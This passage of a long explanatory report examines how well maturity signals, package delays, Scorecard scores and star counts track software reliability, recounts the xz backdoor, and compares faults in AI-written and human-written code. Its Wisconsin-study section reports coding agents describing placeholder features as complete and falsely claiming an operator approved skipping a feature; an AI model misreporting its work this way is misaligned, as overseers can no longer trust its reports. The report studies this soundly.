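If a developer uploads another version in the meantime, the wait starts again. Gilbey explained in *Questions to testing/unstable* in 2001 that the new version would otherwise move forward without its full testing period. This is Littlewood's conservative rule on a small scale, but Debian counts days rather than exposure, so a package that thousands of people use and one that nobody has opened can move to "testing" after the same number of days.

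Programmers have recently adopted similar delays for the outside libraries their programs use, mainly to protect against malware. In March 2026, for example, attackers used a stolen account to publish malicious versions of axios, a JavaScript library. Willison lists seven package managers, the tools that download such libraries, that added or extended a minimum-age setting between September 2025 and April 2026. One of them, pnpm, waits a day by default because people usually detect malware quickly, according to its *Mitigating supply chain attacks*. The update tool Renovate waits three days for JavaScript packages in its recommended settings, according to *package managers need to cool down* (2026).

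*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, and found that 135 had adopted the tool's delay setting. The most common delay was seven days. Security was a motive in 83 of the 92 cases where the researchers could establish one.

Renovate originally introduced its delay in 2019 for stability, because publishers on npm, the main source of JavaScript packages, can withdraw a package within 72 hours of releasing it, which could break any program already using it.

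Delaying installation of new versions can protect against malware even if everyone waits, because automated scanners and security researchers examine new packages without waiting for users to install them. But most ordinary faults come to light only when people run the new version, so if everyone waits seven days, users will just discover those faults seven days later.

Seven days is also short compared with the months or years that many faults stay hidden. The protection is limited even against malware. Socket, a security company, reports the objection that an attacker can write code that stays harmless until the waiting period ends.

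Waiting delays fixes as well as new faults. Debian's "testing" collection gets security fixes more slowly than "unstable" or the official release, so the Debian Wiki recommends that users of "testing" install those fixes from "unstable". This makes sense for a known vulnerability, because attackers may already be exploiting it, while a new fault in the fix is only a possibility.

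## Which signs of open-source maturity track reliability?

Waiting to adopt a program helps only if other people use it in the meantime and report what goes wrong. People choosing an open-source library usually can't tell whether this has happened, so they rely on maturity signals. These are visible traits, such as a long history or many contributors, that people take as evidence of reliability.

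| Signal | How people measure it | What they infer from it |
|---|---|---|
| Age | Time since the first release | Users have already hit the common faults |
| Release history | Number and dates of published versions | Somebody still ships fixes |
| Contributors | People or employers whose changes the project accepted | Several people understand the code |
| Issue closure | Share of reports closed, or time taken to close them | Maintainers respond to problems |
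| Downloads | Requests to the site that distributes the package | Many people use it |
| Stars | GitHub users who clicked a "Star" button | Many people like it |
| Tests | Whether tests run on every change, or how many lines they cover | Changes rarely break working features |

None of these signs measures how often software fails. Downloads come closest to measuring exposure, but a company's build servers may download a library hundreds of times a day, and a copy that a bank downloaded once may run all year. Signs can also contradict each other. *Wolves in the Repository* (Przymus and Durieux, 2025) mentions core-js, a JavaScript library with 32 million downloads a week, as an example of the risk to users when a maintainer becomes unavailable.

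CHAOSS, a Linux Foundation project, publishes standard definitions for many such measures. Its "contributor absence factor" is the smallest number of people who together make half of a project's contributions. A factor of one is a good reason to worry about who will fix the next fault, but it doesn't show how many faults the software has.

### Scorecard and the Best Practices Badge

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) offers a tool called Scorecard to help people judge whether the outside libraries they depend on are safe. It runs up to 18 automatic checks on a project and scores each from 0 to 10. The overall score is a weighted average of the checks, leaving out any without a clear result. *Do Software Security Practices Yield Fewer Vulnerabilities?* (Zahan, Shohan and colleagues, 2022) lists the weights as 10 for practices whose absence poses a critical risk, 7.5 for high, 5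 for medium and 2.5 for low.

Scorecard treats a lack of code review as a high risk and a lack of automated tests as a low one. If those were the only two checks, a project that tested every change and reviewed none would get 2.5 out of 10, while one that did the opposite would get 7.5. The tool detects whether a project follows a practice but doesn't measure the results, so tests that check almost nothing can still earn full marks. It can also miss good tests because it can't recognise every way of running them, so its documentation warns that a low score for testing isn't a definitive sign of risk.

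The "Maintained" check gives full marks to projects with at least one commit a week over the past 90 days. *Forecasting the Maintained Score from the OpenSSF Scorecard* (2026) reports an earlier finding that 75.9% of packages on PyPI, the main source of Python libraries, scored 0. A library that has worked without changes for five years would score badly. The "proven in use" rules for safety systems instead favour software that stays the same, because they count only the failure-free running of an unchanged version.

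Low overall scores are normal even for respected projects. *Operationalizing Research Software for Supply Chain Security* (2026) reports a median score of 3.9 for Apache Software Foundation projects, which include some of the most widely used open-source programs, and 2.9 for research software.

OpenSSF also awards a Best Practices Badge at three levels: passing, silver and gold. Projects certify themselves against a list of practices. Badge pages, such as OpenSSF's *shim-audit-verify*, state that no set of practices can guarantee defect-free software. In one OpenSSF Scorecard report, a passing-level badge earns 5 out of 10 on a check with the lowest weight.

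### Do higher scores go with fewer vulnerabilities?

Zahan and colleagues compared Scorecard results with reported vulnerabilities in 2,422 packages from PyPI and npm. Each extra point on the score went with 0.5 more vulnerabilities, although they had expected fewer. The score explained only 4% of the variation in vulnerabilities between packages, and models that used the individual checks explained at most 12%.

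Popularity may explain the result. The packages averaged 72 million downloads a year, and more people look for vulnerabilities in heavily used packages. Zahan and colleagues cite Meneely's earlier finding that projects with more developers had more vulnerabilities. The study also couldn't show whether a good score helps a project avoid vulnerabilities altogether, because every package in the sample had at least one reported vulnerability.

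Zahan and Williams tested this again on 146,951 npm projects in *Prioritizing Security Practice Adoption* (2025) and found the opposite, with higher scores going with fewer vulnerabilities. This time they counted the known vulnerabilities still open in each project and its dependencies, and controlled for age, size, downloads and contributors. The regression coefficient was −1.4 per point, which they interpret as 1.4 fewer vulnerabilities. But the model uses logarithms, so that coefficient would usually mean a drop of about three quarters per point.

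The result is partly circular, because one of the checks in the overall score counts those same vulnerabilities. For a typical npm project, ten checks give a usable result, and their weights add up to 57.5. If the project goes from no open vulnerabilities to ten, its score on that check falls from 10 to 0 and its overall score drops by 1.3 points, even if nothing else changes. That is a large drop when about 90% of the projects score 3.6 or less.

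The results for individual checks are also mixed. When Zahan and Williams compared otherwise similar projects, those with more code review had more known vulnerabilities, perhaps because reviewers find them. Projects with higher overall scores took about 75 days longer to replace vulnerable dependencies, although the regression had linked higher scores to faster replacement.

*AgOSS* (2026) compared 55 agricultural projects (median score 3.3) with 11 other projects (median score 5.2). The higher-scoring group had more known vulnerabilities in its dependencies, but it also had more dependencies. The number of vulnerabilities per dependency did not differ significantly between the groups.

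Scorecard is therefore useful for finding practices a project could adopt, but a difference of a point or two is a poor reason to trust one library over another. These studies also measured only known vulnerabilities, so they don't show whether programs with better scores fail less often in ordinary use.

### Counting fake stars

Starring a project on GitHub takes one click, and merchants sell stars in batches of 50 or 100. *Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) searched GitHub's public records from July 2019 to December 2024 for fake stars. It looked for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time.

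One study found about six million suspected fake stars on GitHub. Excluding projects that had probably not sought them left 18,617 that appeared to have run fake-star campaigns. At the peak in July 2024, these made up about one in six of the projects that received at least 50 stars that month. Some may be innocent, but GitHub had already deleted 90% of the suspected projects, compared with 5% of a random sample. The study's detection method also caught 81% of the projects on a separate list from a known malware campaign.

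Most of the deleted projects had names that suggested pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots, and were probably malware. Only 229 of the suspected projects had published a package for other programmers to install, and most of those packages had no known users among open-source projects. Fake stars are therefore a bigger danger to people downloading programs from search results than to people choosing between established libraries.

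Buying stars didn't work well as advertising either. A 1% increase in fake stars was associated with 0.07% more real stars the next month, about a fifth of the gain associated with a 1% increase in real stars. After two months, the association for fake stars turned negative. He and colleagues cite research that found even real stars correlate only moderately with downloads and installations, and they advise against relying on star counts alone for important decisions.

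### Fitting a growth model to GitHub issues

Most open-source projects have no formal test phase, so they lack the kind of failure data that reliability growth models need. *Modeling and Assessing Software Reliability in Open-Source Projects* (2025) describes a tool that uses their public issue lists instead. The user enters a project's name, and the tool downloads its closed issues, plots their cumulative number against days since the first one, and fits five growth models, including the Goel-Okumoto and S-shaped curves. It then shows which model fits best.

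The researchers demonstrated the tool on MPAndroidChart, a library for drawing charts on Android phones. They concluded that the project was becoming more reliable because new issues had become rarer and maintainers had closed a large share of the old ones. That may be true, but new issues would also become rarer if programmers switched to another library, and the tool has no data on how much people use the program. It measures calendar time, which worked poorly for Tandem's engineers even with a full-time test group.

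The paper acknowledges that the issues include duplicates, feature requests and reports that maintainers rejected. MPAndroidChart's issue list, for example, accepts both bug reports and feature requests. A project that receives many feature requests because people like it would therefore appear to have many faults.

Counting only closed issues can also distort the curve. Suppose users report 50 faults a month and maintainers take three months to close each one. If the tool plots closed issues by the date users opened them, it will show none for the last three months, so the curve will flatten even though users are still reporting 50 faults a month. A maintainer could also raise the closure rate by closing old issues without fixing them.

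AI-generated bug reports can also change issue counts when the code has not changed. In May 2026, Willison described how such reports, of varying quality, had flooded the forum of SQLite, a database that runs inside many other programs. The project moved them to a separate forum. A growth model fitted to those reports would show a sudden increase in faults, even though the program is more than 25 years old.

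### The xz backdoor

Nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use the xz project's compression library, according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026). One volunteer had maintained the project since 2009. In October 2021, somebody using the name Jia Tan began sending small improvements. *Towards Socio-Technical Topology-Aware Adaptive Threat Detection in Software Supply Chains* (2025) attributes more than 500 patches across several projects to Jia Tan.

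In 2022, other accounts, some of them probably fake, pressed the maintainer to accept more help. Jia Tan gained permission to change the code, published releases, answered users' questions and moved the project to GitHub. Przymus and Durieux found that most of this work was documentation and translation. Such contributions build a reputation without attracting much scrutiny.

By the usual signals, xz was improving, and the attacker was producing much of that improvement. The project was old and very widely used, with a second active maintainer, regular releases and a growing test collection. In early 2024 that second maintainer, Jia Tan, hid malicious code in compressed files that looked like test data. A script that unpacked it was in the published release but not in the main code repository, where a reviewer would normally look. On some Linux systems, the code would have let the attacker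 take control through SSH, the program administrators use to log in remotely.

Freund, a database developer, discovered the xz backdoor after noticing that failed SSH logins took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3 (Freund, 2024, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*). By then the compromised versions had been out for about a month, mostly in pre-release editions of Linux. As far as Przymus and Durieux know, nobody exploited the backdoor.

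xz did poorly on some Scorecard checks when jvt.me's *What can we learn about the backdooring of xz/liblzma* (2024) ran the tool on the day of the disclosure. The project scored 0 for code review, because nobody had reviewed 29 of the last 30 sets of changes, and 0 for protecting its main branch. These were real weaknesses, but they would hardly have distinguished xz from other projects, since about three quarters of the npm projects in Zahan and Williams's study also scored 0 for code review.

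Other checks were easy to pass even after someone had weakened the protection they were meant to confirm. In July 2023, Jia Tan turned off a feature in the project's automated fuzz testing that might have exposed the attack. Scorecard's fuzzing check, as Zahan and colleagues describe it, only looks for the project's name on a list of projects that use Google's fuzzing service.

The case isn't evidence that xz compressed files badly. Only eight commits were malicious, and *Beneath the Mask* (2025) notes that most of Jia Tan's legitimate-looking contributions are still in the code. But users trusted a version that had been public for a month because older versions had been reliable, and they couldn't judge the new maintainer's intentions from signs of competent maintenance.

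### When care becomes cheap to imitate

Jia Tan took 2.6 years to build a reputation. Przymus and Durieux warn that language models could make the same kind of believable contributions much easier to produce. They suggest crediting automated changes to the tool that made them, so that a person can't build a reputation from them.

The same problem affects honest projects. Good documentation and thorough tests used to take weeks of work, so careless programmers rarely bothered. Suppose half of all new projects are careful, and that 90% of the careful ones and 10% of the careless ones have both. A project with both then has a 90% chance of being careful, up from 50% for new projects overall. If AI lets 80% of careless projects have both, that chance drops to 53%.

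Willison (2026) says in *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like* that in half an hour they can produce a project with a hundred commits, a polished introduction and tests for every line. It looks identical to a project that took months, and Willison can't tell the difference even in their own work. They still look at commit counts, though. The next day, Willison released a small tool for looking up the number of commits in a project, which they say in *GitHub Repo Stats* they always check.

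Polish may even count against a project. *Don't use an LLM for your README.md* describes how Quinn spent months making a program more robust but gained few new users or stars. Quinn blames the AI-written introduction and thinks readers took it as a sign that the author cared less. This is one programmer's guess, and a project can fail to grow for many other reasons.

A good test catches faults whether a person or an AI wrote it, but having tests no longer shows that somebody thought carefully about the program. Their quality also varies. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) cites a finding by Hora and Robbes that coding agents are more likely than other contributors to add mocks, which are simple stand-ins for real parts of a program. A payment test that uses a mock of the card company can pass even if the real connection doesn't work.

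Agents can produce a long commit history quickly, but it is less clear that AI has already inflated the signals of most existing projects. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) includes a group of projects whose combined commits rose from 151 before they adopted agents to 752 afterward. However, *From Conversation to Contribution* (2026) found that average monthly source-code commits fell from 13.4 to 4.7 after projects adopted AI, while test results stayed stable. The share of commits that changed tests rose only from 5.2% to 6.0%.

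Some signals may instead understate how much a project is used. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) argues that AI tools replace direct contact between users and projects. A programmer whose agent picks a library, installs it and works around its faults may never read the documentation, star the project or report a problem. The library could then appear to be losing users even as its use grows.

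Willison now cares more about whether somebody has used a program than about its tests and documentation, and would prefer one that its author has used every day for two weeks to one that has hardly run. By the zero-failure formula, 20 independent uses a day for two weeks without a failure would put the failure rate below about 1 in 90, provided the author would have noticed any failure. This is weak evidence of reliability, but polished documentation doesn't put any limit on the failure rate.

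For business software, Willison would want at least two other very large companies to have used it successfully for six months. Different users matter because they have different operational profiles, as the gyms and the insurer did with the billing program. An adopter can ask those companies which version they run, what they use it for and what went wrong. A list of logos on a website doesn't provide this information and is easy to fake.

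Dates need checking too. A programmer can set a commit's date to any day, so a history that appears to span a year may have been created in an afternoon. Upload dates on package sites are harder to alter, but they show only that the package existed, not that anybody ran it.

A record of handled incidents is also hard to invent, because the users who had the problem can confirm what happened and later releases show whether it came back. After the xz attack, the original maintainer reviewed almost three years of commits and removed the malicious ones, along with some that were merely hard to maintain. An experienced second maintainer also joined the project. SQLite similarly accepts bug reports from agents, though not code, if they include a test case that reproduces the fault, which a maintainer can run without trusting the sender.

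## Does AI-written code contain more faults, or different ones?

The most direct way to compare human-written and AI-written code is to have people and an AI write the same program, then test both versions in the same way. Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026), in *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, did this at the University of Wisconsin with ten Linux utilities, small programs that people run by typing a command. The AI-written versions had far fewer faults that made them crash. But at an earlier stage, some of them lacked basic functions even though they had passed nearly all of the AI's own tests. Together with studies that used other methods, this suggests that AI-written code has different faults, but it is less clear that it has more.

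### Ten utilities, written twice

The utilities included grep, which searches text; less, which displays a file one screen at a time; and make, which builds programs from source code. People wrote the originals in the programming language C. Shafique and colleagues had agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write new C versions from the user manuals. The agents weren't allowed to read or run the originals. If the manual was ambiguous, a human operator decided what the program should do, sometimes by trying the same input on the original.

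Agents first turned each manual into a checklist of features and a set of tests, and added the original project's tests if these were public. They then designed the program and wrote it one feature at a time until it passed the tests. A new agent, starting without the earlier agents' working notes, audited the result against the manual, and another looked for security faults. The coding agents received these findings, and the cycle repeated. The agents could use the usual tools for finding faults except fuzzing, which the researchers saved for the final comparison.

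The researchers used two kinds of fuzzing. The older kind, which Miller helped to introduce in 1990, feeds a program random data. They generated 4,280 such inputs, about 12 gigabytes in total, and switched the program's options on and off at random. For the newer kind they used AFL++, which starts with valid inputs, alters them at random and keeps the alterations that make the program run new parts of its code. It can therefore reach code that random data would rarely trigger.

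A program failed if it crashed or hung. The researchers traced every failure to its cause, so inputs that triggered the same fault counted as one failure. They found 24 distinct failures.

| | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 15 | 2 |
| Hangs | 4 | 3 |
| Total | 19 | 5 |

The AI-written code had one fewer hang than the human code, but hangs were a larger share of its failures. The study's abstract describes this larger share as the AI-written code being more likely to hang.

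The AI-written version had fewer failures in five of the ten programs and the same number in the other five. If authorship made no difference, all five differences would favour the AI about one time in 32, so luck is an unlikely but not negligible explanation. Six of the 14 extra failures in the human versions were in tnftp, a file-transfer program. Program size explains little of the difference, because the AI-written programs totalled about 66,000 lines and the originals about 72,000.

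### Where the failures came from

Some failures came from libraries that both versions used. Both versions of grep hung because of the GNU library that interprets search patterns. Each extra plus sign in a row can double the library's work, so a pattern with 27 of them can require more than 100 gigabytes of memory. The same library crashed both versions of ptx, a program that makes word indexes. Both versions of tnftp crashed in a library for editing typed commands when the input contained an unmatched quotation mark. That fault was still present after Miller and Heymann had helped report it in 2022.

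Both versions of dc, a calculator, also hung because they tried to compute exact answers hundreds of thousands of digits long. Four of the AI's five failures therefore had a match in the human version. Excluding failures inside libraries, 13 failures came from code people wrote for the utilities and two from code the AI wrote.

The only failure unique to the AI was in ptx, which lists each word in a file along with the text around it. The AI-written version rescans the surrounding text for every word. It took about 10 minutes on an ordinary 100-megabyte file, which the original processed in 15 seconds. In a file with no line breaks, the whole file counts as surrounding text, so the work grows with the square of the file's size. A 2.6-megabyte file of this kind took more than ten minutes, and one ten times as large should take about 100 times as long, or at least 17 hours. The researchers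 had told the agents to avoid inefficient algorithms. A test on a ten-line file would not have revealed the problem.

Many of the failures in the human-written code came from mistakes in handling memory, which C leaves largely to the programmer. For example, dash, which interprets typed commands, uses each character's numerical code to look up an entry in a table. Some characters have negative codes, and one part of the program did not adjust for this, so it read outside the table. The original version of the program less read one item past the end of one table and one byte before the start of another. It also tried to free memory that it had never allocated.

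None of the AI-written code failed in this way, partly because its design left fewer opportunities for such failures. The new version of less has no table of screen rows, so it can't read past the end of one. The new version of make limits how deeply definitions can refer to one another. The original had no such limit for indirect references, so a definition that referred to itself indirectly could crash it.

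In other cases, the AI-written program avoided a crash by doing less. A crash count scores a missing feature the same as one that works without crashing. A fault in the command-editing library crashed the original tnftp on certain characters. The new version avoids this crash because it silently discards accented letters and other non-ASCII characters at its prompt. The new dash rejects an unusual combination of commands that crashed the original.

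The low number of memory errors was also measured after repeated repairs. During the security checks on `less`, the agents' tools detected out-of-bounds reads and more than 200 uses of memory that the program had never set. In one round, agents fixed a place where `less` failed to close a file. They found three more places with the same fault in the next round and another in a later round. The AI-written `make` went through 14 rounds of security checks. The originals didn't go through the same process before the fuzzing, so the experiment compares newly audited AI code with human code as currently released. To isolate the effect of authorship, researchers would have to give the originals the same audits.

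### What the AI's own checks missed

Before the fuzzing, the AI-written make passed all the tests the agents had written for it and went through more than 20 audits against the manual. But when the researchers first tried to use it, it could build little beyond a simple C program. They then had it build the Linux kernel and 17 other pieces of software, including the database PostgreSQL and the video tool FFmpeg. This exposed several missing or incomplete features, which took about another week to fix.

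Eleven command-line options in `less` did nothing because the program accepted and stored the user's choices but never used them. Four audits missed this, and the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some of the agents' tests checked only that a program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. The design had correctly noted that several options needed a way to scroll gradually, but the agents never built it. Four audits and the original project's own tests also missed that an option was absent from `grep`.

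The agents' progress reports were unreliable too. They described features as complete when only a placeholder existed, or claimed that the operator had agreed to skip a feature when the operator had not. Some audits reported faults that didn't exist. One called for grep to reject a negative limit on the number of matching lines, although the manual defines a negative number as no limit. The agents made the change, and the next audit reversed it.

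So many audits should have caught more of the missing features if they had been independent. Suppose each audit had a 20% chance of noticing that a particular feature was missing. Twenty independent audits would all fail to notice only about 1% of the time. The AI-written make was still missing several features, so its audits probably tended to miss the same things. The same model used the same manual to write the checklist, the tests and the code, and then to audit them, so it could easily repeat an earlier misunderstanding of a feature.

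Fuzzing would not have solved this problem, because a version of `make` that ignored every instruction would never crash. If the researchers had relied on fuzzing instead of real builds, the incomplete version might have scored as well as the finished one.

Agents also left out functions in a harder experiment. In *SWE-Recreation*, Xu and Yu (2026) asked agents to rebuild 54 real websites and Android apps after exploring them only through the screen, as a user would. The best of five systems fully reproduced 22.9% of the hidden requirements. Agents failed some requirements because they never discovered the feature, which is less likely when they have a manual.

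The weak tests for `less` are consistent with a wider comparison of human and agent-written tests, covering more than 200,000 files. *Beyond Test Presence* (2026) reports that agents wrote about the same mix of strong and weak checks as people did, and covered some unusual cases that people tend to overlook. But the agents' checks more often followed patterns that don't belong to any recognised testing library, and their tests were more likely to pass on one run and fail on the next, for example because they depended on random numbers.

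### How far the Wisconsin result extends

The ten utilities are small compared with a browser or a database, and the largest had fewer than 20,000 lines. Even within that range, the work became much harder as programs grew. Small programs needed only a few audits, whereas `less` and `make` needed hundreds of commits. The result may not hold for a program a hundred times larger.

The source code of the originals is public, so Claude may have seen it in training. Shafique and colleagues compared the two versions and found no noticeable similarities, but a model could learn which parts of grep tend to go wrong without copying its code. The agents also had manuals refined over many years and, in some cases, tests that recorded past problems. A company building a new product has none of these advantages.

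Skilled researchers supervised the work. They wrote detailed instructions for the agents, including rules for secure C, and knew what to try when a program passed its tests but didn't work. They say the quality of the code depended heavily on this guidance, so the result doesn't apply to someone who writes a one-sentence prompt and installs the output unchecked.

Fuzzing also has a very different operational profile from ordinary use. The originals' 19 failures don't mean that these programs often fail for their users, who rarely type random bytes or 27 plus signs. The fuzzers checked only for crashes and hangs, so a version of grep that silently skipped one matching line in a thousand would have passed. They also weren't designed to detect slow memory growth under load.

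### What static analysis finds

A static analyser reads code without running it and warns about suspicious patterns, which is fast enough for researchers to compare hundreds of thousands of functions, the small units that make up a program. In *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code*, Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori (2025) took 507,044 Python and Java functions from public projects and had three AI models write their own versions from the functions' descriptions. The models were a 2023 version of ChatGPT and two open models, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen2.5-Coder. All three are far behind current models, so the results mainly describe early tools.

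The comparison between Python code written by people and by ChatGPT depends heavily on the counting method. The last row below combines the study's warning counts with its average function lengths.

| | Human | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| All warnings | 429,247 | 185,110 |
| Warnings, leaving out one common rule | 226,988 | 178,002 |
| The same, per thousand lines | about 63 | about 91 |

The rule flags code that uses part of another object that the object's author marked as internal. Experienced programmers often do this on purpose, and the rule produced nearly half of the warnings about human code. Without those warnings, the totals are much closer. ChatGPT's functions were about half as long, so they had more warnings per line. Warnings per function are the fairer measure if both versions of a function do the same job, but nobody checked whether they did, and a short function may be short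 because it leaves out error handling.

The kinds of warning differed more consistently than the totals. The human-written Java had more tangled logic, which is common in projects that have grown over many years. The AI models often wrote functions with inputs that the code never used, a smaller version of the mistake behind the 11 options in less. Security warnings were more common in the AI-written code. In Python, they affected 8.0% of ChatGPT's functions and 5.6% of the human-written ones. In Java, they affected 8.2% of ChatGPT's functions, 19.6% of DeepSeek-Coder's and 3.0% of the human-written ones.

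Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) later extended their comparison to C in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*. They found 13,565 high-severity security warnings in the human-written functions, and between 5,941 and 11,491 in those written by each of the three AI models. Most of the difference came from memory errors, which agrees with the fuzzing results. However, the AI-written functions were generally shorter, and the analyser could find little wrong with the 16% or so of Qwen's functions that were empty or malformed. Code from all three models also contained more race conditions than the human-written code.

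Improta and colleagues then built a test from tasks on which the older models had produced many warnings, and gave 600 of those tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, the model used in the Wisconsin study. The table shows the share of tasks that produced at least one warning.

| Language | General warnings, human | General warnings, Claude | Security warnings, human | Security warnings, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
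| Python | 62.0% | 63.0% | 15.5% | 28.0% |
| Java | 57.5% | 64.5% | 12.5% | 16.0% |
| C | 72.0% | 68.5% | 40.0% | 46.5% |

Claude's code had about as many general warnings as the human programmers' code, 933 compared with 947. Its functions were nearly as long as theirs in Python and Java, and about four fifths as long in C. Claude's code had more security warnings in all three languages, but the difference was clearly larger than chance only in Python. One common type was command injection, which lets an attacker make a program run commands they choose. The percentages don't apply to ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose difficult tasks.

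In the 600 tasks, Claude wrote each function once, with no instructions about security, and its C code drew about as many memory-related warnings as human code. In the Wisconsin study, the same model was given secure-coding rules and its code went through many rounds of audits. None of the failures in that code were memory errors. The two studies used different measures, but the contrast suggests that the checking contributed more to the low crash count in Wisconsin than any natural tendency of the model to write safe C.

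In public projects, however, *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found suspicious security patterns in 2.9% of pull requests from five AI agents and 4.6% of those from people. The study covered pull requests submitted between December 2024 and July 2025. The agents' rate was lower mainly because they less often wrote passwords directly into the code. Among the agents, the rate ranged from 1.6% for Cursor to 9.5% for Claude Code, whose typical pull request was nearly ten times as long as a human one. The search used simple text patterns and covered only eight types of weakness. People also chose which tasks to give the agents and may have kept the most sensitive ones for themselves.

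A program can pass its tests and still get many warnings from a code analyser. In *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) gave five models 4,442 Java tasks and checked the results with an analyser sold by their employer, Sonar. Claude Sonnet 4 passed the most tests, 77%, but had 2.11 warnings for each task it passed. The weakest model, OpenCoder-8B, passed 60% and had 1.45. Claude had fewer warnings per thousand lines, however, at 19.5 compared with 32.5 for OpenCoder. For every model, at least 89% of the warnings were "code smells", signs that code may be hard to maintain, and only 5–8% were for likely bugs. The total number of warnings is therefore mostly a measure of how tidy the code is.

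### What programmers complain about

Tufano, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Issues*, collected problems that programmers had blamed on AI. They found 230 GitHub commits that fixed such problems, and 453 exchanges with ChatGPT in which either the user pointed out a mistake in the code or ChatGPT's reply included an apology for one. They also interviewed 20 people who program with AI. From these sources they listed 87 types of issue, 50 of which were missing from the five earlier lists they used for comparison.

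In the largest group of problems, 39%, the code did the wrong thing. In one case, GitHub's Copilot updated the version number of the OpenSSL library in a script and changed the checksum, a long code that confirms a download is genuine. The version was right, but the checksum was invented, so the script would have downloaded the correct file and then rejected it. About a quarter of the problems stopped the code from building or running, including nearly 70 uses of functions or attributes that don't exist.

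The problems differed by source. Tufano and colleagues found 54 cases in the conversations where the AI had taken a fundamentally wrong approach, but only seven in the commits, probably because programmers rarely commit code when its approach is visibly wrong. Complaints that code was hard to read or maintain came up in 19 of the 20 interviews but made up only about 12% of all recorded problems. Weak tests came up mainly in interviews, perhaps because people seldom mention them in commit messages.

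Incomplete features were a common complaint here too, reported by half of the people interviewed. One programmer asked ChatGPT to add a method to a program, which it did correctly, and then to extend the program to more types of data. The extended version left out the new method.

The list can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than people, because Tufano and colleagues collected no complaints about human code. Programmers may also be more likely to say who made a mistake when it was an AI. Someone who writes "fix silly Copilot mistake" might write only "fix" after making the same mistake themselves.

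Eight of the 20 people interviewed thought that many AI faults resembled human ones, though nearly all had also seen faults that seemed specific to AI. Both observations are plausible, since people often forget to handle missing data but rarely invent a checksum or delete a finished feature while adding another. Some of the stranger mistakes are easy to catch, because a call to a non-existent function usually fails as soon as somebody compiles or runs the code. The commits in the study end in October 2025, and all the conversations were with ChatGPT. Agents that compile and test their own work should now remove many of these mistakes before anybody sees them.

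### Why the measures disagree

A static analysis warning may point to code that never causes a failure. Fuzzing records failures that did happen, but only crashes and hangs on generated inputs. A complaint requires a person to notice the problem, care about it and blame the AI. One measure can therefore reveal a fault that another misses.

| Fault | Static analyser | Fuzzer | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
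| The billing program crashes on 29 February | Probably misses it | Finds it quickly if it generates valid dates | Notice when that date comes up |
| less accepts an option but ignores it | May notice an unused variable | Misses it | Notice if they need the option |
| tnftp crashes if a tab separates two file-name patterns | May warn about an unchecked result | Found it | Probably notice rarely |
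| A function has an argument that it never uses | Warns about it | Misses it | Usually never notice |

A version of `less` with 11 useless options could therefore annoy its users more than the original, even if it had no crashes and the original had three. Similarly, Claude's Python could trigger more security warnings than human code without failing more often in ordinary use, because many of those warnings matter only if somebody attacks the program.

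None of these studies measured how often the software fails under a realistic operational profile, which is what a prospective user most needs to know. The builds of real software with make came closest, but the researchers used them to find and fix problems, not to estimate the finished program's failure rate. Estimating that rate would require running the human and AI versions on the same large sample of real work and checking every result, including those that look normal.

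## Are faults in AI-written code discovered at the same pace as in human code?

Studies that follow AI-written code after projects accept it find no large difference from human code in the first few months. Most of the agents they cover appeared in 2025, so the studies can't show much about later months. This limits the comparison because half of the faults in the Linux kernel's record lasted more than eight months.

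Two groups of code can also have the same number of known faults but very different totals. Suppose people write 1,000 changes containing 40 faults, and half of these are found within a month. An agent writes another 1,000 changes containing 200 faults, and a tenth of these are found within a month. Each group then has 20 known faults, but the human code has 20 left to find and the agent's code has 180. In the Goel-Okumoto model, the agent's code has a larger a (total faults) and a smaller b (the chance of finding each one per unit of time). A count on a single date can't separate a from b, so researchers have to follow both groups long enough to see how the rate of discovery falls.

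### Survival analysis

Medical researchers use survival analysis to study how long patients live after a treatment. The same mathematics applies to the time until somebody changes a line of code or finds a fault in it. It was designed to handle censoring, which occurs when a study ends while some patients are still alive.

Ignoring censoring can produce large errors. Suppose faults take 2.1 years to find on average, with the same chance of discovery every month, and researchers examine code that is one year old. People will have found about 38% of its faults, after an average of five and a half months. Comparing that average with 2.1 years would suggest that people find faults in new code more than four times as fast as in old code, even though the monthly chance of discovery is the same for both.

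The Kaplan-Meier method avoids this by keeping unfinished cases in the calculation for as long as researchers can observe them. Suppose a team watches five new functions. Somebody edits one after a month and another after three months. The other three are still unedited when the team stops watching them, after two, four and six months. Four of the five functions remain unedited after the first month. Just before the edit at three months, the team is still watching three unedited functions, and two of those remain unedited afterward. The estimated chance that a function goes more than three months without an edit is therefore 4/5 × 2/3, or 53%.

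Researchers often compare two groups by their hazards. A group's hazard is the rate at which an event happens among cases that have survived so far, and the hazard ratio is one group's hazard divided by the other's. With a ratio of 0.83, people change the agent's surviving lines at 83% of the rate at which they change surviving human lines. If 34.5% of human lines change over some period, then 1 − 0.655^0.83, or about 30%, of the agent's lines change over the same period.

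### Following 648,959 lines

In *Will It Survive?*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tracked every line that 2,794 merged pull requests added to source files in 215 open-source projects, excluding generated files and copies of third-party libraries. Slightly more than half of the pull requests came from agents, mainly GitHub's Copilot, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin. The researchers recorded when each line was first changed or deleted. They stopped tracking at the end of 2025, at least five months after each line was added.

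Some projects rewrite their code constantly and others hardly touch it, so Rahman and colleagues compared agent and human code within the same project. Their model of the hazard is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁ × agent + β₂ × ln(1 + lines) + β₃ × ln(1 + files))

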